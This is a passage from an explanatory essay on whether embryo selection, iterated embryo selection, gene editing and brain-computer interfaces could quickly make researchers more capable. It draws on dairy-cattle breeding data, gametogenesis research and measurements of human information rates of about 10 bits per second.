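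The fourfold figure is slightly too high because it assumes that IQs would be as spread out as before. Choosing the top embryo removes some of the variation between siblings, so the standard deviation would fall from 15 to about 14.5, and the share above 145 would a little more than triple. The calculation also leaves out embryos that fail to implant and assumes that IQs follow a bell curve even at scores where tests are unreliable. If the number of research posts stayed the same, a smaller share of applicants would succeed, but they would be better qualified, and the average researcher might score up to 7 points higher.

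Very few parents currently choose among embryos. About 2.8 percent of American births in 2024, or roughly 100,000, followed IVF. If every one of those families had chosen among ten embryos by predicted IQ, the average IQ of all American children born that year would have risen by 0.2 points. Nearly 5,000 of those children will score above 145, and the selection would have added 300 to 450 more. If one IVF family in a hundred had chosen this way, it would have added three or four.

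Some couples who could conceive naturally might use IVF to have a child with a higher score. They would face weeks of injections, an operation to collect the eggs, a small risk of serious complications and a bill of tens of thousands of dollars, for an uncertain gain of about 5 points. Shulman and Bostrom judged that if only about one birth in 400 involved selection, the effect on society would be negligible within a generation.

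### When the chosen children could do research

An embryo chosen in the autumn of 2026 would be born in 2027. If the child followed the ages Jones found for innovators in 2000, they would start active research in about 2058 and could find a better method between about 2063 and 2068. Shulman and Bostrom's 50-year period ends in 2064, so barely one cycle fits within it.

Meanwhile, other people will improve the method. If the companies are right, the estimated gain with five embryos roughly doubled between 2019 and 2026, from 2.5 points to more than 5. Researchers who were not themselves selected as embryos achieved this, mostly by collecting more data and analysing it better. At a similar pace, researchers will have made most of the remaining possible improvements to the scores long before 2058. A selected child who became a geneticist would then have to improve something else, such as the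 number of embryos or the number of rounds of selection before a child is born.

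## Breeding many generations in the laboratory, and editing genes

Extra rounds of selection before birth would help most if each round were quick. Animal breeders weigh the size of a genetic gain against the time it takes by using the breeder's equation, which for annual gain is

annual gain = i × r × σ / L.

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average candidate. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between an animal's predicted and true genetic merit. The genetic standard deviation, σ, measures how much the candidates differ genetically, and L is the generation length. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* gives the equation in this form. Crop breeders use it too, with L as the length of a breeding cycle, according to *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection*.

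The numerator of the equation is the gain per generation, which for embryo selection is about 7 IQ points with ten embryos, if the testing companies are right. If every couple in a population chose this way and generation length stayed at 26.9 years, average IQ would rise by about 0.26 points a year. IQ scores rose at a similar rate, 0.28 points a year, during the 20th century without any genetic selection. A shorter generation could raise the annual gain far more than additional embryos or better genetic scores would. Cutting L from 27 years to six months would multiply the annual gain by more than fifty.

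### What happened in dairy cattle

Bulls don't produce milk, so dairy breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters' milk. They had to wait for him to mature, and then for his daughters to be born, grow up, have calves and start giving milk. Since January 2009, American breeders have had official predictions based on a calf's DNA and the milk records of earlier cows, so they can choose a bull while he is still a calf.

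García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, used the national dairy database to measure the effect on Holsteins, the main American dairy breed. The average age of a bull's father when the bull was born fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and the mother's fell from about 4 to nearly 2.5. Annual genetic gain rose by 50 to 100 percent for yields of milk, fat and protein, and three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which had barely been improving before. These last three traits depend only weakly on an animal's genes, so breeders learn little from one cow's record and gain more from a prediction based on thousands of records.

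A DNA test at birth is less accurate than the records of a bull's daughters, but it shortens the generation. If the accuracy is 0.9 with daughters' records and 0.7 with DNA alone, dividing by generation lengths of 7 and 2.5 years gives 0.13 and 0.28, so the DNA test improves the herd more than twice as fast. The actual increase in yield was smaller, partly because fathers of bulls are only one of four routes by which genes reach the next generation, and the others did not all speed up as much.

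French breeders also started using DNA predictions in 2009. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that generation length halved for Holstein bulls but annual gain rose by only 33 percent. Halving generation length alone would have doubled annual gain, so the gain per generation must have fallen by about a third. In the other two breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, the gain per generation fell by only about a tenth.

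Faster breeding also has drawbacks. Between 1964 and 2004, average annual milk yield in American Holsteins rose by 79 percent, but by the end cows needed about 30 days longer to conceive, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. Milk yield and fertility did not change in an unselected herd that University of Minnesota researchers kept under the same conditions throughout, so selection for milk had almost certainly reduced fertility. Breeders later reversed the decline by selecting for fertility too, which they could do only because they had measured fertility.

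Inbreeding has also increased. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* puts the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins at 0.12 in 2011 and 0.15 in 2016. A calf with a coefficient of 0.15 has inherited identical DNA from both parents across about 15 percent of its genome, which exposes harmful variants that a second, different copy would have masked.

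Breeders can save little more time this way, because they already collect semen from very young bulls and eggs from heifer calves. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025), expects generation length to fall little further without advanced laboratory methods. Those methods would breed from cells, without waiting for animals to grow up.

Cattle breeding is not an improvement loop, because it improves the animals but not the breeders who do the genetics. The breeders can check each prediction about a cow within a few years, when she starts giving milk.

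### Iterated embryo selection

Breeding from cells is called iterated embryo selection when applied to people. Livestock geneticists had the idea first. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traced it to a 1998 paper by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher. The proposal for humans dates from 2009, when Carl Shulman described it, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow independently proposed it for humans in a 2013 article and called it "in vitro eugenics".

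Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. Researchers create embryos from donated eggs and sperm, read their DNA and keep the ones with the best scores.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into new eggs and sperm.
3. They fertilise eggs from one line of cells with sperm from another, producing embryos whose genetic parents were themselves embryos.
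4. They repeat the process until the gains have built up, and only then does anyone carry an embryo to term.

Each new round combines favourable variants from different donors. After five rounds, an embryo can descend from up to 32 donors, so it can inherit a combination of variants that no single couple carries. It has the same amount of DNA as any other embryo, but each round of selection was a chance to discard the less favourable half.

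*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's assumption that new eggs and sperm would mature in "6 months or less". The table uses six months and shows the gain they projected from choosing the best of ten embryos in each round. The last column scales their figures down to the accuracy Nucleus claims for its current score.

| Rounds | Time in the laboratory | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom | Gain at Nucleus's claimed accuracy |
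|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 years | less than 65 | less than 40 |
| 10 | 5 years | less than 130 | less than 80 |

The figures for several rounds are upper limits because the returns diminish. Selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on, so after a few rounds most of the embryos share the same favourable variants and the best is only slightly better than the rest. Shulman and Bostrom did not estimate how far the real gains would fall below these limits.

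A gain of 40 points from average donors would produce children with an average IQ of 140, like Yudkowsky's hypothetical generation. A gain of 130 points has no clear meaning, because no test can measure an IQ of 230 and nobody has ever had the combination of variants it would require. The physicist Stephen Hsu speculated that gains of 30 or more standard deviations might be possible, citing breeders' results with farm animals. In the discussion of Sparrow's article, Shulman cautioned against this comparison. Wild cattle gained nothing from producing enormous amounts of milk, so breeders had easy improvements to make, whereas natural selection has probably already favoured intelligence in people.

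Inbreeding would also be a danger, as in cattle, so Shulman and Bostrom wanted either many donors or extra selection against harmful variants. The child would be only distantly related to any one donor. With 32 donors, each would contribute about 3 percent of the child's genes, roughly what a person shares with a second cousin. Parents could cross the final line with their own eggs or sperm, but that would remove about half of the gain. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, suggests in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that the process might cost between $1 million and $100 million, a wide range that reflects how little is known. A laboratory could spread the cost by using one improved line for many children.

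### Making eggs and sperm

The scheme depends on in vitro gametogenesis, which so far works fully only in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan grew mouse stem cells into eggs entirely in a dish, fertilised them and obtained healthy pups, though only a few percent of the embryos survived to birth. In 2023 Hayashi's team made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 7 of 630 embryos became pups with two fathers. Making eggs from male cells would help iterated selection, since the best two embryos in a round may be the same sex.

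Human eggs and sperm are harder to make from stem cells. *Assisted Reproductive Technology* reports that scientists at Kyoto University made their precursors this way in 2024. The next stage is meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes from 46 to 23 and shuffles the DNA from the two parents. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, a 2026 review, describes human cells that have started meiosis and others that resemble eggs and have an egg's outer coat. No one has yet used stem cells to make a human egg that can be fertilised and develop normally.

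Sperm are no further along. According to *Fertility preservation in prepubertal boys*, another 2026 review, no one has produced functional human sperm outside the testis. *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* reports that the mouse is still the only species in which anyone has completed the process in a dish. Surrounding cells in the ovary or testis help eggs and sperm develop by sending them signals at particular times, and biologists know little about those signals outside rodents and a few primates.

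In September 2025 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells by another method. The researchers removed the nucleus from a donated egg, put in the nucleus of a skin cell, and induced the egg to discard about half of the chromosomes. They fertilised 82 eggs made this way. About 9 percent developed for six days, long enough for a clinic to transfer them, but all had abnormal chromosomes. The eggs had discarded chromosomes more or less at random, so some embryos had two copies of one chromosome and none of another.

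The Oregon method might one day help women who have no eggs of their own, but it would do little for selection. Each new egg uses up a donated one, so a clinic would have no more eggs than before. Iterated selection needs stem cells that can produce eggs in large numbers, as Hayashi's mouse cells do.

Matt Krisiloff, who runs Conception, a Californian company working on human eggs, said at a conference in 2025 that a proof-of-concept method might be ready within the next few years (*Conference report*). He has a commercial interest in that forecast, and a proof of concept would still be far from a safe baby. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and some genes need different marks in eggs and sperm. Eggs and sperm made in the laboratory often have the wrong marks, according to *Genetic and Epigenetic Risks of Male Infertility in ART*. Such an error might be tolerable in a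 single round, but iterated selection would repeat the risky step five or ten times.

If iterated embryo selection became reliable, dairy cattle breeders would probably adopt it long before a fertility clinic could, so dairy cattle are a good place to look for early progress. Breeders have DNA records for more than 10 million animals, a strong financial motive and far fewer ethical restrictions, but they do not use the method.

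### Editing an embryo

Editing could avoid some of these rounds by writing favourable variants directly into an embryo, including ones that neither parent has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of genetic material to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. The original version cuts both strands there, and the cell then repairs the break. Newer versions change one or a few letters without cutting both strands.

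Intelligence is a poor target for gene editing because no common variant affects it much. Branwen estimates the expected gain by multiplying the number of edits a scientist can safely make, the effect of each, and the chance that the edited variant actually affects intelligence. With 5 edits, 0.2 IQ points per edit and a 10 percent chance, the expected gain is 0.1 points. He notes that even if scientists knew exactly which variants to edit, 5 edits would add only 1 point.

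The 10 percent figure reflects a problem that affects editing but not embryo selection. A variant that helps a polygenic score pick an embryo may have no effect itself and may only be inherited along with a nearby variant that affects the brain. Editing the first variant alone would then do nothing. Geneticists can narrow down the candidates by using larger samples and by comparing populations in which different variants are inherited together, but they have done this for only a small share of the variants linked to intelligence.

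At 0.2 points per edit, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits if each changed the right variant, or 750 if only one in ten did. Each edit also risks an unintended change elsewhere. If that risk were one in a thousand, an embryo with 750 edits would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one unintended change. In 2019 scientists made about 2,600 edits in a single cell, up from about 60. But they targeted a sequence that occurs many times in the genome, which is much easier than changing hundreds of different places.

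Real embryos have fared badly even with one edit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had not reproduced the natural mutation that gives this resistance, and the evidence suggested that some of the girls' cells carried different edits from others. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues used CRISPR on human embryos to try to repair a mutation that causes blindness. In about half of the embryos the cut never healed, and cells often lost much or all of the chromosome.

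Scientists could avoid some of these failures by editing stem cells, reading their DNA and keeping only those with the right changes. *How to Make Superbabies*, a widely read 2025 essay on LessWrong, argued for large-scale editing of this kind. To make a child, though, scientists would have to turn the edited cells into eggs, sperm or a healthy embryo, and would face the same obstacles as in iterated selection. Branwen suggests that if a genome needs thousands of changes, it may be simpler to synthesise whole chromosomes. He put the cost of synthesising a human genome at around $1 billion and expected it to fall to between $10 million and $30 million by about 2035.

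Edits may also affect other traits, because many variants have several effects. A change that improves memory could also raise the risk of a disease in middle age. The discussion of Sparrow's article describes an extreme case, a family with a rare mutation in the gene RIMS1. Its carriers seemed to score about 25 IQ points higher, but they began to go blind in their twenties. Nobody has found a second such family, so the gain may not be real. Common variants are safer because millions of healthy people already carry them, but nobody carries hundreds of deliberately chosen ones, so the safety of such a combination is untested.

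### Companies and the law

Several companies started work on embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, led by the biochemist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million in funding, and Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics. Both companies say they want to prevent serious inherited diseases, which often come from a single gene and so need only one edit. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, has spoken of enhancement as a later aim.

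None of them could legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in most rich countries. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it. Since 2015 the United States Congress has used its annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving an edited embryo. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

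These rules delay the first use of embryo editing and also slow what researchers can learn from it. A company might find a country that allows embryo editing, and The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. But a few births in a permissive country would not provide the large trials, careful records and decades of follow-up that researchers need. Work on disease prevention could still lay much of the groundwork for enhancement, because both need accurate tools and safety tests.

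### Editing an adult

Gene editing in adults is the only genetic route that doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up. If it worked on scientists, the cycle could be as short as 5 to 10 years plus the time for trials. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a December 2023 post on LessWrong, proposed sending editing tools into cells throughout an adult's brain to change many variants linked to intelligence.

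The main obstacle is delivering the editor to the right cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for his mutation, which had left his liver unable to remove toxic ammonia from his blood. They injected the editor into his bloodstream in tiny fat particles. This method suits the liver, where such particles collect, but the cells that line the brain's blood vessels keep most large molecules and particles out of the brain.

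Some viruses can get into the brain, and doctors already use harmless ones to carry genes. But the usual kind, adeno-associated virus, is too small to hold most editors, so scientists have to split the editor between two viruses, both of which must reach the same cell. The patient's immune system then learns to recognise the virus, which makes a second dose much less likely to work. An improvement loop would need repeated doses, because people who had received one generation of editors would also have to receive the next.

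In 2025 Alexander Sousa, David Liu and colleagues corrected mutations in the brains of newborn mice with a severe movement disorder, and the mice lived longer and had milder symptoms. The work shows that editing can reach enough brain cells to treat a disease caused by one faulty gene. An adult human brain is thousands of times larger, with about 86 billion neurons, and enhancement would require hundreds of small changes in most of them. Neurons are almost never replaced, so a harmful mistake would be permanent.

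Even perfectly delivered edits might come too late in an adult. Many of the genes linked to intelligence are most active before birth, when the brain is forming, and editing them in a 35-year-old wouldn't change how the brain formed. Others affect how neurons signal to each other throughout life, so adult editing could provide part of the gain, but nobody knows how much. Researchers could find out quickly by giving adults the same tests before and after treatment.

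### Scores that go out of date

Each round of selection makes the embryos less genetically similar to the people whose data produced the polygenic score. Soon all the selected embryos carry the variants that raise the score most. The remaining differences come from variants whose effects are poorly estimated or missing from the score, so the score becomes less accurate as the embryos become more alike. Using many donors would reduce inbreeding, but donors of different ancestries would make the score less accurate from the start.

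Each meiosis also separates some of the variants in the score from the neighbouring variants that affect the brain. This happens slowly, and over ten rounds it would do little damage when the two variants are close together. Branwen argues that it doesn't matter for ordinary embryo selection, because geneticists will have produced many better scores before the children have children. His argument doesn't work for iterated selection, because ten genetic generations would pass in five years and none of the embryos would grow up to supply new data.

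Cattle breeders avoid this problem by constantly adding records from new animals. When they first adopted DNA predictions, many asked whether they could spend less on measuring cows, but Cole says it is now clear that further improvement requires continued data collection. A Holstein born this year will give her first milk in about two years, but a child from a tenth-round embryo would have to be at least six or seven to take a useful intelligence test and about forty to show whether she was a better researcher.

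### One leap or a repeating loop

*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a speculative post on LessWrong, compared gene editing to a program rewriting its own source code and asked whether people could improve themselves this way faster than AI could. One reader replied that there might be "a single great leap" if someone worked out how to make dramatically smarter people without trial and error. But he argued that a rapid series of improvements was impossible because each one would take at least 12 years. By Jones's figures for when scientists make discoveries, 12 years is far too short.

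Iterated embryo selection shortens the genetic generation but not the cycle time. Ten rounds in the laboratory would take five years. The resulting embryos would then take 37 to 42 years to grow into researchers and find a better method, so the full cycle would last 42 to 47 years, slightly longer than with ordinary embryo selection. If the technology were ready in 2036, the children would be born in about 2042, start active research in about 2073 and find a better method between about 2078 and 2083.

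The gain per cycle could be much larger, though. If each cycle doubled what a researcher could discover, ability would grow by about 1.5 percent a year, nearly five times as fast as with a 10 percent gain every 30 years. That would be remarkably fast for humans, but it requires every cycle to produce another doubling.

That is unlikely if the next leap uses the same method. After ten rounds, selection would have used up much of the useful variation among the donors. Researchers could bring in new donors, but most of their favourable variants would already be in the selected line. The next big gain might require variants that no person has ever had. Scientists would need to understand how genes build a brain to design those variants, and would need to follow the first children for decades to test them safely on people.

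Enhanced scientists might be good at this problem. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a reader rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. Another participant replied that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because there isn't enough time to learn them all.

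## Brain-computer interfaces

One proposed way round that shortage of time is to connect the brain to a computer, so that a scientist could use stored knowledge without first learning it. No existing device does this. The most capable brain-computer interfaces are surgical implants, which researchers have so far given to people who are paralysed, cannot speak or have epilepsy.

Brain-computer interfaces are an appealing route to self-enhancement because they work in adults and engineers can redesign them in a few years. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, put its first implant into a person in January 2024. Two years later it was planning a version with 3,000 electrodes instead of 1,000, according to Tesla Mag, a French website that follows Musk's companies. Software updates can also improve an implant that is already in someone's head. But an improvement loop needs better researchers,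 and implants could improve every year without making their users better at research.

### From neurons to words

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect from about a tenth of a millimetre away. Most implants that record these pulses sit in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, because it stays active when a paralysed person tries to move. A cell there might fire 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the person tries to move a hand to the right, and 10 times when they try to move it to the left. One cell's firing is too erratic to rely on, but a computer can estimate the intended direction and speed by combining the signals of a hundred cells.

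The program that does this is called a decoder. Researchers train it by asking the person to attempt a series of known movements while the computer learns which pattern of pulses goes with each. The patterns drift, so researchers usually have to repeat some of the training. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, Daniel Rubin, a neurologist who works on one such system, compares it to a musical instrument that needs tuning each day.

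Rubin's system comes from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals. The user looks at an ordinary on-screen keyboard, where each letter stands for a finger and a movement (up, down or curled). Ten fingers and three movements give 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet. A language model, which predicts likely words, corrects the result. Speech implants work similarly. They record cells that control the lips, tongue and jaw, estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and use a language model to turn the sounds into words.

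Electrodes can also pass current into the brain and make cells fire. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues used this to give a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic hand, and he grasped objects faster with that sense than without it.

### What implants could do by late 2026

The BrainGate team published results from a brain-computer interface for typing in Nature Neuroscience in March 2026. One of the two participants, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. The other, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement, typed more slowly. Both used the system where they lived, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*.

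Speech implants are faster. One from Edward Chang's group in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, but got a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported up to 97 percent accuracy in the New England Journal of Medicine (UC Davis Health's *New brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again*). The patient, Casey Harrell, had four electrode arrays, each 3 millimetres square. In a 2025 preprint, the team reported that he had used the implant for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, and had kept a full-time job. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes a later system that lets a man with ALS change his tone and sing, with almost no delay.

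Neuralink's figures come mostly from the company itself. It measures cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In its test, people click on whichever square of a grid lights up. Picking one square out of 900 takes just under 10 bits, so one correct click a second on a grid that size would score just under 10 bits per second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several of its participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 it announced a record of 11.32, which it attributed to training its decoders on 50,000 hours of recordings. It said this training also kept the decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

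Neuralink says participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Its speech results are at an earlier stage. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the pace of conversation, and presented early data at an ALS meeting in October. In a demonstration earlier in the year, the system made errors and had a delay of a few seconds, according to Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient*.

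American regulators have not approved any of these devices for general use. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink said it had permission for a pivotal trial in people with ALS. A pivotal trial is a large study that can support an application for approval. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) describes it as the first such trial in the United States. More than 30 people had received the implant by then. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would run (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

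All of these implants restore something the user had lost. They can still help research by bringing back people who would otherwise have had to leave it. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, has gone back to studying neuroscience, and another, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. The implants add able researchers but don't raise anyone above their former ability.

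### Ten bits per second

Musk has said that Neuralink's larger aim is to let people live in symbiosis with AI by fixing their "bandwidth problem", which he blames on slow fingers. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the fingers are not the problem.

Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit, compared with the five or six bits it would carry if all the keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister explained in The Transmitter that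 the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one takes 10 bits.

Zheng and Meister then looked for tasks in which movement could not be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one takes 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds. In another contest, people memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which takes 226 bits.

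| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English narration | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The figure of 10 is rounded from a wide range of estimates. The estimates for listening to speech (13) and speaking (39) differ mainly because they measure predictability differently. The higher one accounts only for the previous syllable, while a real listener uses the whole conversation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude. That is too rough to show whether an implant could double a person's rate, but good enough to judge a proposal to multiply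 the rate by thousands.

The same calculation allows a fairer comparison of implants that produce text. The table uses one bit per character and ignores errors, which overstates the performance of the speech implant from San Francisco.

| Source of the text | Evidence | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | journal article | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | company statement | up to 40 | 3.3 |
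| Davis speech implant at home | preprint | 56 | 4.7 |
| San Francisco speech implant | journal article | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | | 120 | 10 |

Neuralink's 11.32 bits per second for clicking doesn't mean that its users write faster than an expert typist. Clicking on a lit square requires almost no thought, and each click counts for more bits than a typed letter because a random square is much harder to predict than the next letter of a sentence.

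Taking in information is even less likely to be the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. People act on about 10 bits per second. Conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time, whereas the senses handle many at once. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining a hundred together would give them an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

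Zheng and Meister predict that Musk, with a brain implant, would communicate with his computer at roughly the rate of a telephone call. If they are right, the same would be true of a scientist with a perfect implant. The implant would also save her little time. A 6,000-word paper contains about 30,000 bits by their method, so an expert typist could copy it out in 50 minutes, while the research behind it may have taken a year. If reading, typing and clicking took up a quarter of her working day and an implant cut that time to zero, she would get a third more done. A later implant could not add to that gain, because those tasks would already take no time.

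### What the critics count

Critics of the figure mostly object that it leaves out unconscious processes. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025)). He and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. A person crossing rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what the feet and inner ears detect, while the conscious mind does little more than choose where to go.

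*Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, from the Texas implant company Paradromics, estimates this at about 465 bits per second. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and records them ten times a second. Ten positions correspond to 3.32 bits, and 14 × 3.32 × 10 is about 465. This calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, a mistake Zheng and Meister avoided with the typist. An elbow that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still nearly straight, and when people walk, their hips, knees and ankles move together. The true figure must be well below 465, though it could still be above 10.

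Paradromics' better argument concerns what patients want. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person who can speak could tell a robot to bring a drink, and that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person. The company replies that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it, and that people want to move their own arms. This is a good reason to build implants with many electrodes, but it has no bearing on whether such an implant would improve a healthy scientist, who can already see and move her arms.

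The company largely agrees with its critics on that point. In another article, it says that how limited the mind is compared with the body seems to overturn the idea that input and output are what hold people back.

Paradromics also reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and used the implant's recordings to work out which tones they had heard. The test shows how much information an implant can pick up from the part of the brain that handles sound, but it doesn't measure how fast a person could express ideas.

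### What more electrodes would add

Musk's forecasts assume that more electrodes will lead to faster communication. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three quantities that are often lumped together as "bandwidth": how many signals the hardware can record, how much a decoder can infer from them about what the brain is doing, and how much the person can choose, confirm and endorse as something they meant to say. The third is usually much the smallest.

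Recording more brain activity would not necessarily help a person communicate faster. Suppose a scientist is about to answer a colleague's question. An implant with enough electrodes might detect three words she is considering, her irritation at being interrupted and the start of a movement towards her coffee. A decoder could use these signals to predict what she will do, but sending them to the colleague would transmit more information without communicating her answer any faster, and she would probably not want them shared.

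Early gains could still be large, because more electrodes reduce errors and good prediction saves the user from choosing every letter. After that, Jiang expects progress to depend increasingly on how quickly people form intentions. He also notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution while the rhythms of their activity stayed much the same, which suggests that the brain's timing matches that of the body it controls. His argument rests on general principles rather than an experiment. He accepts that all existing measurements come from people using natural bodies, so a faster hidden stream of thought remains possible.

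Work on inner speech gives a rough check on whether thought is faster than speech. In slides for a hearing of the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) showed a system that decoded imagined sentences at 146 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 50 words and 29 percent of words wrong. That is about the pace of ordinary talk, even though the person didn't have to move their mouth. A single demonstration using sentences can't rule out faster thought in some other form. The slides also describe a password for keeping unintended inner speech private.

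Some decoding experiments have included healthy people, but they did not test enhancement. Meta trained a system on about 22,000 sentences that nine volunteers typed while a scanner outside the head recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The system recovered text that the keyboard had already captured.

Writing skills into the brain looks harder still. A pianist's skill depends on her hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not produce a second pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation might help people learn faster but could not replace practice. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which matter most to a scientist, could be written in directly.

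### Stimulating memory

The experiments closest to enhancement involve people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in their brains for a week or two to find where seizures begin, and some patients agree to memory tests during that time.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported on a device that stimulates the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. Patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next when the patient later answered correctly. They then used a mathematical model of this relationship to stimulate the second part with the pattern that should accompany a successful memory. Patients improved by about 37 percent over their own baseline, and by about 35 percent when the delay was much longer.

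Only a few patients received the stimulation, and a later study was less encouraging. In 2024 the same group tested a simpler version in 14 people, using fixed stimulation patterns for categories of images, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed noticeably in about 22 percent of the patient-category combinations, and some of these changes were for the worse. Changes were more common in patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

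In a 2018 experiment led by Youssef Ezzyat in Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania, 25 patients learned lists of words while a computer predicted from their brain activity whether they were likely to remember each word. When the computer predicted that a patient would probably forget, it stimulated the side of the brain near the temple. Recall improved by about 15 percent, which on average is less than one extra word for a patient who would otherwise have remembered four out of twelve. In 2023 the group reported a gain of about 19 percent in eight people with traumatic brain injuries.

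The effect of brain stimulation on memory depends heavily on when and where it is applied. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs, Kahana and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse in 49 patients. The following year Ezzyat and Kahana reported that stimulation tended to help when the brain was in a poor state for learning and to harm when it was already in a good one. In 2023 Maya Geva-Sagiv, Itzhak Fried and colleagues found that recognition improved the next morning when they stimulated the front of patients' brains during sleep, in step with the slow waves that help fix new memories.

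As with stimulants, people who perform worse to begin with seem to gain most. A system that corrects lapses can at best bring a person up to the level of their own good moments. It would be useful to a tired scientist, but a second version would have fewer lapses left to correct. Many of the patients had poor memories because of epilepsy or injuries, and remembering a word list is a small part of doing research.

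### The case for merging with machines

Musk's argument for a much closer connection starts from the limits of language. A speaker has to compress an idea into words, and the listener usually loses some of it when rebuilding it. A direct link might pass on the idea itself. It might also connect a person to an AI system so closely that using it would feel like remembering.

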